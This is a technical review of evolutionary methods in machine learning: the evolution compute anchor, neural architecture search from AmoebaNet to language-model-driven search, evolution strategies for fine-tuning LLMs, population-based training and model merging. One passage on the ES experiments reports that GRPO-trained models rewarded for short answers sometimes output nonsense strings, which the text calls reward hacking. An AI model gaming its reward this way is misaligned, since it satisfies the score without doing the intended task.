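
The figure for evolution is extremely uncertain, but it is broadly consistent with one rough check. In a draft report, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt took the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun and converted it into computation at the efficiency of the human body or the human brain. This gave upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. These differ from the figure by a factor of two to five, which hardly matters at this scale.

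Training usually takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token. The K2 Team's largest model has about 375 billion weights and had 17 trillion tokens of pretraining and midtraining, so it used at most about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP before RL. Closed laboratories have probably done larger training runs but seldom publish the figures. Even a run a thousand times larger than the K2 Team's would use less than a trillionth of the compute Cotra estimates for evolution.

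Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a 2025 review by John Crox found Cotra had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as computing power. Even if computation grew tenfold every year, it would take over 15 years to get from the K2 Team's model to 10⁴¹ FLOP, so repeating evolution is out of reach for now. We can't infer much from this about searches that start from a pretrained model, because they don't have to rediscover language or perception.

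One reply is that evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so natural selection often works against them. Much of the selection was also for other things, such as success in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. An engineer could select for intelligence directly and avoid much of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all we know. Five would reduce Cotra's figure to 10³⁶ FLOP, which is still far too much, while about 15 would reduce it to the scale of the K2 Team's model. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether evolving intelligence would take a feasible amount of compute.

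These estimates also leave out the computation an engineer would need to simulate an environment, since organisms evolved in a physical world that already existed. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to quantify this extra computation and made little progress. Shulman and Bostrom think a simple artificial environment designed to reward reasoning might work better than a realistic one.

Shulman and Bostrom's other point is a bigger problem for anyone who treats evolution as proof that intelligence is easy to evolve. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the intelligent inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Our own existence therefore can't show by itself that one planet's worth of computation is usually enough, and evolving intelligence reliably could take many planets' worth.

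How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random observer from the set of all observers. Every evolved observer comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so our existence is no evidence that this happens often. Under the self-indication assumption, we should also favour theories on which more observers exist. This strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such a strong conclusion from so little evidence may seem objectionable.

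Other animals provide evidence that doesn't depend on the self-indication assumption. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Both lineages later evolved complex learning, memory and tool use, so those steps probably didn't require extraordinary luck. But that ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once on Earth, and no other surviving lineage has reached human-level intelligence. The evolution of the first neurons or the last step to human intelligence could still have been extremely unlikely.

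## Evolutionary neural architecture search: rise, decline and partial return

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of a network's operations and the connections between them. Evolutionary search had a clear success in 2018 with the image classifier AmoebaNet-A. Within two years, researchers had shown that much simpler searches did nearly as well, and developers were getting larger gains by scaling up the transformer. Evolutionary architecture search has since made a partial return, with language models writing the candidate designs.

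### Regularized evolution step by step

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) searched for small building blocks, called cells, rather than whole networks. A fixed outer plan stacks these cells into a full classifier. A cell processes an image in five steps. Each step takes two of the signals available so far, applies one of eight operations to each, and adds the results. A typical operation is a convolution, which slides a small filter across the image. The classifier uses two kinds of cell, one of which shrinks the image.

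Writing down both cells takes only about 98 bits, so they are small enough to be a suitable target for selection.

The search starts with 100 random designs. The program trains a small version of each on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and uses its accuracy on held-out images as its fitness. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw 25 designs at random from the 100 and choose the most accurate as the parent. This is known as tournament selection.
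2. Copy the parent and make one random change, either replacing an operation or connecting one of its inputs to a different signal. One time in 20, leave the copy unchanged.
3. Train the child from scratch and measure its accuracy.
4. Add the child to the population and remove the oldest design, however accurate it is.

The last step is unusual. A common form of tournament selection removes the worst design in the sample, so a good one can stay indefinitely. Each design has a 22% chance of being sampled in each round. If the program removes designs by age, each stays for 100 rounds, so even the best can expect only about 22 children. If it removes the worst instead, a design that nothing overtakes could have more than 4,000 in a search of 20,000 designs.

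Training is noisy, so a mediocre design sometimes scores well by luck. With removal by age, a design can persist only through copies and close relatives, which have to train well again. Real and colleagues speculated that this is why removal by age helps. It did better in most of their small experiments and in an artificial problem where noise was the only difficulty.

### AmoebaNet-A's record

Real and colleagues compared evolution with RL and random search, using the same training code and hardware. They ran each method five times, with 20,000 designs per run, and each run used 450 graphics processors (GPUs) for about seven days. In the RL version, a separate network writes each design piece by piece and receives the design's accuracy as its reward. Evolution reached half of the maximum accuracy in roughly half the time RL took. By the end, the two were about equally accurate, but the evolved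 networks needed less computation to run. Both did better than random search.

The team then enlarged its best evolved design and trained it on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories.

| Network | Source of the design | Weights | Correct first guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-Path-Net-131 | People | 80 million | 81.5% |
| NASNet-A | RL | 89 million | 82.7% |
| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution | 87 million | 82.8% |
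| AmoebaNet-A, enlarged | Evolution | 469 million | 83.9% |

AmoebaNet-A's 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet was a record at the time, and it was the first evolved classifier to beat hand-designed ones on that benchmark. However, nearly half of its 2.4-point lead over the best hand-designed network in the comparison came from making it five times larger, and the comparison included no hand-designed network of that size. Evolution and reinforcement learning produced equally accurate networks, but evolution was simpler and faster.

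### Cheaper searches and random designs

Evolutionary search declined partly because it took a lot of compute, since the AmoebaNet searches trained every candidate separately. DARTS, a 2018 method, instead puts all the possible operations at every position in one network and gives each an adjustable share of the output. Gradient descent trains these shares together with the weights, and DARTS then keeps the operations with the largest shares. This approach, called differentiable search, compares a great many designs in a single training run.

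*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested how much of this complexity was necessary. Its main method kept one large network whose weights all the candidate designs share, but chose the designs at random. For each small batch of training data, the program picks a random design and updates only the weights that design uses. It then scores thousands of random designs with the shared weights, without training them individually, and retrains the best from scratch. The paper also tested a simpler method, random search with early stopping, which starts training many random designs and repeatedly gives the best quarter four times as much training.

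| Method | Search cost in GPU-days | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution (AmoebaNet-B, a relative of AmoebaNet-A) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| DARTS, as published | 5 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |

On a language-modelling benchmark, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than the 55.7 for DARTS (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). But when Li and Talwalkar repeated their search with a different random seed, the result was 56.5. A single run could easily have put either method ahead, and many published papers reported only one run. None of the 12 recent conference papers they examined provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

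AmoebaNet-B still has the lowest error in the table, but it came from a different set of possible designs, and its search used more than 300 times as much computation as the random search. Real and colleagues had also put random search at a disadvantage by training every random candidate in full. Their experiment showed that evolution makes better use of 20,000 full evaluations than random search does, but a developer could get most of the benefit with far less computation.

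Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, helped explain why random designs did so well. They tested eight published search methods on five image datasets. For each of the 40 combinations, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random designs from the same search space, and trained all 16 networks the same way. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the searched designs were less accurate on average than the random ones. NSGANet, which uses a genetic algorithm, had the best average across the five datasets but beat random designs by only about 1%.

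The possible designs were too similar for a search to gain much. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the set that DARTS uses, and all of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56% on CIFAR-10. Replacing the available operations with deliberately poor ones lowered the typical score by only 0.18 points, while changing the training recipe, for example by training for longer and altering the images in more ways, changed the score by over 3 points. People had designed both the recipe and the general layout of the cells, so most of the accuracy came from choices they made before the search began.

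These criticisms apply to NAS in general, so they give no reason to prefer RL or gradients to evolution. But they greatly reduce how much of the final network's accuracy can be attributed to any search method.

The transformer then changed the goal of architecture search. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws suggested that developers would gain more from adding computation than from rearranging a transformer. As scaling grew more expensive, the one good reason left to search was to find a design that learned as much with less computation.

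### Primer and the search for a cheaper transformer

A Google team pursued this goal with far fewer restrictions on the possible designs (*Primer*; So, Mańke et al., 2021). Each candidate was a program made of basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Even attention, which combines information from different tokens, had to be built from these operations. This freedom made most random candidates useless. Among random programs as long as the transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The team therefore started from copies of the transformer and altered them by regularized evolution.

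The fitness of a candidate was its prediction error after a fixed amount of computation. This measure accounts for both speed and learning, so a change that doubles the time per training step still helps if the model learns three times as much from each step. To save computation, the program stopped weak candidates early and used 7 hours of training to estimate the result after 24. An average evaluation took about 1.1 hours on one of Google's TPU chips. The search tested about 25,000 candidates, and the team retrained the best 100.

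The winning design, also called Primer, needed less than half the transformer's computation to reach the same quality on the search task. Most of the improvement came from two changes:

- **Squared ReLU:** one part of a transformer layer replaces negative numbers with zero, a function called ReLU. Primer also squares the positive ones, so 3 becomes 9.
- **A short filter in attention:** before attention compares tokens, the filter mixes each token's internal values with those of the two tokens before it.

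Evolution also left changes in the program that didn't help. Primer multiplied some internal values by −1.12, which had no effect on quality, and shared some weights within attention, which generally made quality worse. Researchers had to remove the changes one at a time to find out which were useful, and then recommended an ordinary transformer with just the two changes above.

The savings also appeared in larger models. With 537 million weights, Primer needed 4.2 times less computation than the original version of T5, an earlier Google language model. It needed half as much computation as a transformer with several later human-designed improvements, and this comparison is the fairer measure of what evolution added. With 1.9 billion weights, Primer matched a GPT-3-style transformer on a set of 27 tasks using a third of the training computation.

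The search also saved more compute than it used. It took roughly 30,000 TPU-hours, including the retraining. The GPT-3-style transformer used about 72,000 hours on newer, faster chips, and Primer saved about 48,000 of those hours in a single training run. If a similar saving carried over to frontier scale, it would be many thousands of times the compute used in the search.

### Whether improvements survive elsewhere

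Architecture changes that work in one laboratory's code often fail to help in another's. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, which appeared shortly before Primer, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one code base. Their standard model had 223 million weights, and they kept the training settings fixed. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same code base.

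The Evolved Transformer, an earlier product of evolution from 2019, was among the failures. It finished pretraining with a loss of 1.863, compared with 1.838 for the standard transformer. Errors in rebuilding the techniques could explain such results, but Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. The Primer team partly addressed this worry by finding savings in three separate code bases without adjusting the training settings for Primer.

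Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer changes and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 modifications in a model with 1.2 billion weights, trained each version on 23 billion tokens, and measured its average accuracy on 12 sets of test questions. Even if none of the modifications had any effect, there would be a 62% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The team therefore set a stricter threshold, and only two improvements passed it. At 3 billion weights, one of the two made training break down in all three attempts.

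Squared ReLU was one of the 19. It raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 48.8% in the smaller model, which wasn't enough to pass the stricter threshold, and from 49.9% to 50.8% in the larger one, with a single run of each version. The standard model already used SwiGLU, a newer function that people had designed for the same part of the layer, so much of the benefit of squared ReLU may have been available without evolution. The study doesn't refute the original result, because it didn't include Primer's other main change, the filter in attention, and it measured accuracy rather than computation saved.

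The study also gives some evidence on how well small tests predict larger ones. Zhao and colleagues successfully trained seven promising modifications at 3 billion weights, and all seven still beat the standard model. Two that had done badly at 1.2 billion weights did badly again. But the order of the seven changed completely, and the best at the smaller size came sixth at the larger. The agreement between the two sizes on which modifications help is also weaker than it looks, because the team compared all seven with a single run of the standard model. If that run happened to do unusually badly, all seven would look better than they are.

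The results also show that loss can be a poor fitness measure. One change to attention raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy by 16 points. A search that selected only on loss would have ranked that design close to the standard one.

### Language models as architects

Some recent architecture search doesn't use evolution. Puzzle, from NVIDIA, searches for a more efficient version of a trained language model. It trains alternative versions of each layer to imitate the original and measures how much each replacement would reduce quality. It then solves a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no choices, to find the best combination within given limits on memory and speed. Puzzle doesn't generate new candidates from earlier ones, as an evolutionary method would. It is good evidence that architecture search is useful after training, but it doesn't support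 evolutionary search in particular.

In ASI-ARCH and the related system ASI-Evolve, language models propose the architectures. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, applied ASI-ARCH to linear attention, a family of designs whose computation grows in proportion to the length of a text, rather than with its square as in ordinary attention. In each round, the program gives a language model one of the ten best designs so far as a parent, four others as examples, and relevant notes from a library based on about 100 research papers. The model describes an idea and writes the code for it. Other models check whether the idea is new, fix errors and analyse the results. The method is evolutionary because parents are selected and new designs inherit from them, although the variation is far from random.

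The fitness score is the average of three parts: the improvement in loss, the improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's rating of the design. The first two parts level off when gains are large, so the model's rating has more influence late in the search.

The search ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million weights. About three-quarters of these, 1,350, produced designs that passed the program's filters and beat DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers, so that baseline can't be very hard to beat. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of the designs with 340 million weights and 1 billion training tokens, and 105 still beat DeltaNet. They call these 105 designs "state-of-the-art", but the label refers to their own controlled comparison.

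The team also trained five of the designs with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens. The best beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points in average accuracy, while Mamba2, a strong human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34. Most of the best design's gain came from benchmarks that the search had used to select designs. It led DeltaNet by 1.5 points on those, but by only 0.25 points on six new benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model of similar size varied by about 0.2 points, although on different tests, so the gain on new benchmarks could be mostly noise.

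All five new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet on the same hardware and used 40% to 100% more memory. DeltaNet could therefore have trained on at least a fifth more text in the same time. The Primer search would have penalised the slower designs automatically, because it gave every candidate the same amount of compute.

It is hard to tell how much evolution contributed here. When the team had a language model classify the sources of the ideas in the 105 successful designs, it attributed 49% to the research literature, 45% to the analysis of earlier experiments and under 7% to original thinking. Across all the designs, the share from earlier experiments was only 38%, which suggests that building on past results helped. But a language model's guess about where an idea came from is weak evidence. The team also compared ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary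 system, using the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-ARCH produced a valid design in 37% of its attempts and OpenEvolve in 8%. Since both systems build on earlier candidates, the comparison doesn't show what the same model would have achieved with 120 independent attempts, a baseline that has also proved important in program search.

### From small tests to frontier models

Training 340 million weights on 1 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, millions of times fewer than a frontier training run. Tests of this size can show that a design works at all and can eliminate very bad ones. They also use only about three tokens per weight, compared with 20 for Hoffmann and colleagues' model, so the results mainly reflect how quickly a design learns early in training. The tests with 1.3 billion weights are more informative, but still used hundreds of thousands of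 times less computation than a frontier run.

Closed laboratories seldom publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell how many evolved parts their models contain. At least one very large open model does contain one. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, released in 2024 with 340 billion weights, uses squared ReLU, an activation function found by Primer's evolutionary search. The rest of the model is a fairly standard transformer, and gradient descent trained all its weights. Researchers had studied similar functions before Primer, so people might well have tried squared ReLU in a transformer without an evolutionary search. Evolution has therefore been at most a useful component of architecture design. Its best result is a few simple changes that may reduce the compute needed for training, and nothing here suggests that it has been the main source of new capability.

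## Evolving network weights: evolution strategies, population-based training and model merging

Evolution strategies (ES) search for a network's weights by testing random changes, whereas architecture search leaves the weights to gradient descent. For decades researchers used ES only on small networks. Since 2025 several groups have used it to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, sometimes matching the results of RL.

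### The evolution strategies update

Let θ stand for all the weights of a network and F for its fitness. In each round, the program draws n lists of random numbers, ε₁ to εₙ, with one number per weight. The numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The program then scores n altered copies of the network, with weights θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the changes. If copy i scores Fᵢ, the update is

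θ ← θ + (α/nσ) Σ Fᵢεᵢ

where α is the learning rate. Each copy pulls the weights towards its own random change in proportion to its score. All the copies therefore contribute to a single new parent, whereas the genetic algorithm keeps a population of separate ones.

This update estimates a gradient, although the program never differentiates F. Consider the average score of all the copies one could draw around θ:

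J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

Here E means the average over all random draws. Let x be the weights of one copy. The density of copies at x is proportional to exp(−|x − θ|²/2σ²). When θ moves, the score at each x stays the same and only the density changes. Differentiating the density with respect to θ multiplies it by (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. The gradient of the average score is therefore

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε].

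Averaging over n copies instead of all possible ones gives the sum in the update.

J is a smoothed version of F. Suppose the score jumps from 0 to 1 when a weight passes 2. The slope of F is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. If the weight is 1.9 and σ is 0.1, about 16% of the copies have a weight above 2. That share grows as the weight increases, which gives J a useful slope.

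In an example with two weights, the score is F = −(w₁ − 3)² − (w₂ − 1)², which is highest at (3, 1). The search starts at (1, 2), where F = −5, and uses σ = 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the changes below are all +1 or −1 rather than draws from a bell curve.

| Change ε | Altered weights | Score F | F × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (1.1, 2.1) | −4.82 | (−4.82, −4.82) |
| (−1, −1) | (0.9, 1.9) | −5.22 | (5.22, 5.22) |
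| (+1, −1) | (1.1, 1.9) | −4.42 | (−4.42, 4.42) |
| (−1, +1) | (0.9, 2.1) | −5.62 | (5.62, −5.62) |

The last column adds up to (1.6, −0.8). Dividing by nσ = 0.4 gives (4, −2), which is exactly the gradient of F at this point. With α = 0.1, the weights move to (1.4, 1.8) and the score rises to −3.2.

With only the first two copies, the estimate would have been (2, 2). The score would still have improved, but the second weight would have moved the wrong way, because both weights changed together in those two copies.

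### Why many weights were expected to defeat it

This confusion gets worse as the number of weights grows, since each test returns one number and the gradient has one component per weight. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated the error in the estimated gradient when the score changes linearly over the range tested. With d weights and N pairs of opposite changes, the mean squared error is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the true gradient. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in a language model has about 16.8 million weights, so with 30 pairs the random part of the estimate would be about 750 times as long as the true gradient.

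Earlier experiments had used populations of over a thousand, and by some accounts 10,000 or more, on networks with at most a few million weights. These numbers made ES seem hopeless for networks with billions of weights, so some researchers applied it only to a model's last layer or to a small add-on.

### Fine-tuning with thirty copies

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied ES to all the weights of seven language models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, with a population of only 30. Their program stores the random seed for each change rather than the change itself. It alters the model layer by layer, scores it, then regenerates the change from its seed to undo it. It also rescales the scores in each round to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the update moves the weights away from changes that scored below average.

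The main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Training ran for 500 rounds on 200 problems. The comparison methods were GRPO and PPO, two common forms of RL. GRPO scores each attempt against the average of its group, as in the K2 Team's training, while PPO usually trains a second network to predict the reward. All the methods had the same number of evaluations, which if anything favours RL, since RL also needs backward passes.

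ES did best on all seven models. It raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO. On the smallest model it reached 14.4%, while neither RL method got above 0.5%. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every ES run but tried four combinations of settings for each RL method on each model.

They also rewarded a model for short answers, training on two questions and evaluating on eight. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless a penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. This didn't happen in any of the ES runs, but the test is too small to show that ES generally resists this kind of reward hacking.

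### Comparisons with stronger baselines

The closest thing to a failed replication comes from Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They used the ES code from Qiu and colleagues with a different implementation of GRPO. They tested two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight combinations. The two studies share two models on Countdown:

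| Model | Study | Best GRPO result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

On the Llama model, ES scored about the same in both studies, while GRPO's score more than doubled in the second. On the Qwen model, both methods scored higher in the second study, but GRPO improved far more. The original RL baselines were probably weak, although Abdi and colleagues also mention differences in how the two teams evaluated the models.

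In other comparisons, the two methods performed similarly. Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *ESSAM*, criticised the use of just 200 training problems and ran a more standard test on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Across their models, plain ES averaged 76.0%, PPO 77.7%, and both GRPO and their own variant of ES 78.3%. Their variant moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score, estimates the best update from there, and applies that update to the original weights. This favours weights that still score well after small changes.

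*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) tested a newer model with 4 billion weights on four tasks. ES beat GRPO on three tasks after 100 rounds and on all four after 300. Together, the experiments show that ES can match RL on short tasks with checkable answers, but they don't support the original claim that ES is far better.

### Random drift and forgetting

It is still surprising that 30 copies are enough. Hoy and colleagues explain this by separating the few directions in weight space that affect the task from the vast number that hardly matter. The small useful part of each step points the same way every round in the directions that matter, so it adds up, while the weights move randomly in the others.

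Their theory predicts that after T rounds with a population of N, this wandering moves the weights a squared distance of α²dT/N from where they started. In their experiments, α was 0.00075, N was 30 and d was about 4 billion. The formula gives distances of 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, so nearly all the movement was random drift. GRPO reached similar accuracy while moving the weights about a hundredth as far.

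The drift can do some harm. Hoy and colleagues trained the model on their four tasks in turn and then tested its general knowledge on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Its score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose slightly to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, its score rose by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues found clearer harm. Their ES model had almost stopped improving at Countdown after about 200 rounds, but with further training its score on an older skill, choosing sensible endings for short texts, fell by about 10%.

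Stopping early limits the damage, and a larger population should too. By the same formula, 100 times as many copies would reduce the drift to a tenth. But training with large populations is slow in ordinary ES.

### EGGROLL's cheaper perturbations

Graphics processors are fast when they load a matrix once and use it for many calculations. In ordinary ES, every copy of the network has its own version of every matrix, so the processor spends most of its time moving data. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) addresses this with EGGROLL, a method that restricts the random changes to a simpler form.

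For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, EGGROLL draws a random matrix A with m rows and r columns and another, B, with n rows and r columns. The change to the weights is

E = ABᵀ/√r

where Bᵀ is B turned on its side, and dividing by √r keeps the typical size of the entries the same for any r. The number r is called the rank, and it can be as low as 1. If A is then the column (1, −2) and B is the column (3, 1), E has the rows (3, 1) and (−6, −2). Each row is a multiple of the same row, so r = 1 is a severe restriction on any single change. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix it also means drawing 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million.

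The saving in time comes from never building the altered matrix. For an input u and shared weights M, the output of an altered layer is

u(M + σE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + (σ/√r)(uB)Aᵀ.

All the copies use the same M, so the processor can calculate the first term for the whole population in one efficient operation. The second term adds a correction for each copy, which takes little computation. Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold speed-up over ordinary ES for billion-weight models at large population sizes, reaching up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model. The combined update can have a rank above 1 because it adds up many different changes.

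Given the same hardware and the same amount of time, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown and GRPO reached 23%, using a model with 1.5 billion weights. EGGROLL also did better on GSM8K with a 7-billion-weight model. However, both models belonged to the RWKV family, whose design leaves more memory free for extra copies. On one graphics processor, EGGROLL could run 1,024 attempts at once and GRPO could run 64. The two methods performed about equally well with Qwen models, which are ordinary transformers, and this result is more relevant to frontier models.

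In the largest experiment, a model with 14 billion weights improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME. Sarkar and colleagues could not compare this with GRPO, which needed too much memory.

They also trained a small language model from scratch, with all its weights stored as 8-bit integers. With a population of 1,048,576, it reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation. But ES took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the transformer used plain gradient descent rather than the adaptive methods that developers normally prefer. Both results are very poor by current standards, since large language models achieve less than one bit per byte. The experiment shows that pretraining without gradients is possible but takes an enormous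 amount of compute even at a tiny scale. That compute requirement fits the earlier count of how few bits a score conveys.

### The cost of rank one

In a September 2026 analysis of EGGROLL, Kaya and Hashemi found that the error of ordinary evolution strategies includes a factor of mn + 1 for an m × n matrix, and that using rank-r changes adds 2(m + n + 1)/r to that factor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank-1 changes increase the sampling variance by only 0.098%. In their training runs, rank 8 gave no reliable improvement over rank 1 and made each round 12% to 25% slower.

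Using rank 1 can also bias the average update, and a larger population wouldn't correct this. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a score function on which EGGROLL moves away from the best point even with an unlimited population. The bias disappears if the score is a quadratic function of the weights, and it shrinks as σ does. They found little sign of the bias in two small blocks of a real language model, with 256 weights each. The average update from 8,192 pairs of opposite changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the gradient from backpropagation, where 1 means the same direction. ES thus needed over 16,000 evaluations to approximate the gradient for 256 weights, while one backward pass computes it for every weight in the model.

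Their improved version, LOO-ROLL, tests each change once instead of in pairs, and compares the resulting score with the average score of the other copies. It did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings in the same running time. For a model with 14 billion weights, accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on GSM8K and from 45% to 53% on a harder set of math problems.

When both versions had the same number of evaluations, LOO-ROLL's updates had half the squared error, but accuracy was nearly always about the same. The gains came from fitting in more updates, which suggests that noise in each update wasn't the main limit. The main experiments compared only versions of ES, so they don't show whether LOO-ROLL beats RL.

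### Where training without backpropagation could matter

Evolution strategies (ES) could help train systems that backpropagation can't handle, but they have a distinct advantage over RL only when the part being trained isn't differentiable. RL can already train models that use tools, compilers and websites, because it differentiates only the model's own token probabilities.

Spiking neural networks are hard to train with backpropagation because their neurons either fire or don't, and the jump between the two has no useful slope. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (Patankar and Gowda, 2026) used EGGROLL, a low-rank evolution strategy, to train a small spiking network to recognise handwritten digits. It reached 79% accuracy, compared with 94% for backpropagation with a smooth approximation of the jump. Patankar and Gowda attribute the gap partly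 to a short training run. Even so, engineers can often replace the non-differentiable part of a network with something differentiable. ES may be more useful on special chips that can't run backpropagation at all, but this experiment didn't test that because it ran on an ordinary graphics processor.

The case for ES is stronger on low-precision hardware and where memory is limited. ES only runs the model, so it can use the same number format as ordinary use and needs little more memory. When Sarkar and colleagues converted a 7-billion-weight model to 8-bit integers, it could no longer solve any GSM8K problems, and ES restored part of that ability. Sun and colleagues report that their ES variant used about a tenth as much memory as GRPO and an eighteenth as much as PPO. RL that trains only a small LoRA add-on is harder to beat, because it also saves memory and worked as well as full RL in Thinking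 Machines Lab's experiments.

ES could also suit long tasks that end in a single score. GRPO makes a random choice at every token and gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so the noise grows with the length of the attempt. Qiu and colleagues' fine-tuning method randomly changes the weights once per copy and makes no other random choices, which they argue makes ES more stable on long tasks. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Countdown is a short puzzle, and the 14-billion-weight model was limited to 5,000 thinking tokens. Tasks that take an agent hours would be a better test. ES wouldn't avoid the main use of compute on such tasks, because each copy would have to complete the whole task before getting a score.

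For now, ES is a plausible component of fine-tuning when memory is scarce. It is not a realistic replacement for backpropagation in pretraining.

### Population-based training

Selection can also act on networks that gradient descent is training. Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced one such method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). The method starts many training runs in parallel, each with its own random weights and settings, such as the learning rate. Periodically, runs that are doing badly copy the weights and settings of better ones. In a common version, a run in the bottom 20% copies from one in the top 20%, then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 and continues training.

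Because the copy keeps the weights its parent has learned, the program can try a new setting without restarting training. The settings can also change during training, so the search finds a schedule rather than a single value. On Atari games, agents trained this way scored an average of 181% of the human level, compared with 147% for agents whose settings stayed fixed. The gain for a transformer that translated text was much smaller. In 2019, DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in teams in a 3D video game, and the agents beat strong human players. The population also supplied opponents and teammates of varying skill, so not all of the benefit came from tuning settings.

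Population-based training remains available in general tuning software such as Ray Tune and in NVIDIA's tools for training simulated robots. It suits RL in simulation, where runs take fairly little compute and the best settings change as the agent learns. It is a poor fit for frontier pretraining, because a population of 20 takes 20 times as much compute as one run. It also favours short-term gains. Lowering the learning rate often improves the score immediately, so selection may favour lowering it too early, even if a higher rate would have led to a better final model.

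### Evolutionary model merging

Model merging avoids most of that cost by combining the weights of finished models into one network, usually without further training. The models normally have to descend from the same pretrained model for their weights to be compatible. Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of their ES-trained and GRPO-trained models in several proportions, and every mixture performed about as well as the two originals.

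In *Evolutionary optimization of model merging recipes* (2025), Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used evolution to choose what proportion of each model's weight changes to include in a merge. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the shared ancestor, 0.56 in a mathematics model and 0.47 in a Japanese one. If the merge takes 70% of the first model's change and 60% of the second's, the new weight is 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.06 − 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.524. The proportions can differ from layer to layer. The program tries many sets of proportions, scores each merged model on a set of problems, and draws the next sets from around the best ones. It uses a form of ES that also learns which proportions tend to work well together. Another version leaves the weights unchanged and chooses which layers of the different models to run and in what order.

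Their best-known merge combined a Japanese model with two mathematics models, each with 7 billion weights. On Japanese mathematics problems, the three originals scored between about 10% and 30%. Merging their weights produced a model that scored 52%, and adding the search over layers raised the score to 55%. The merge combined Japanese and mathematics skills that the originals already had separately, which is still valuable when nobody has a single model with both.

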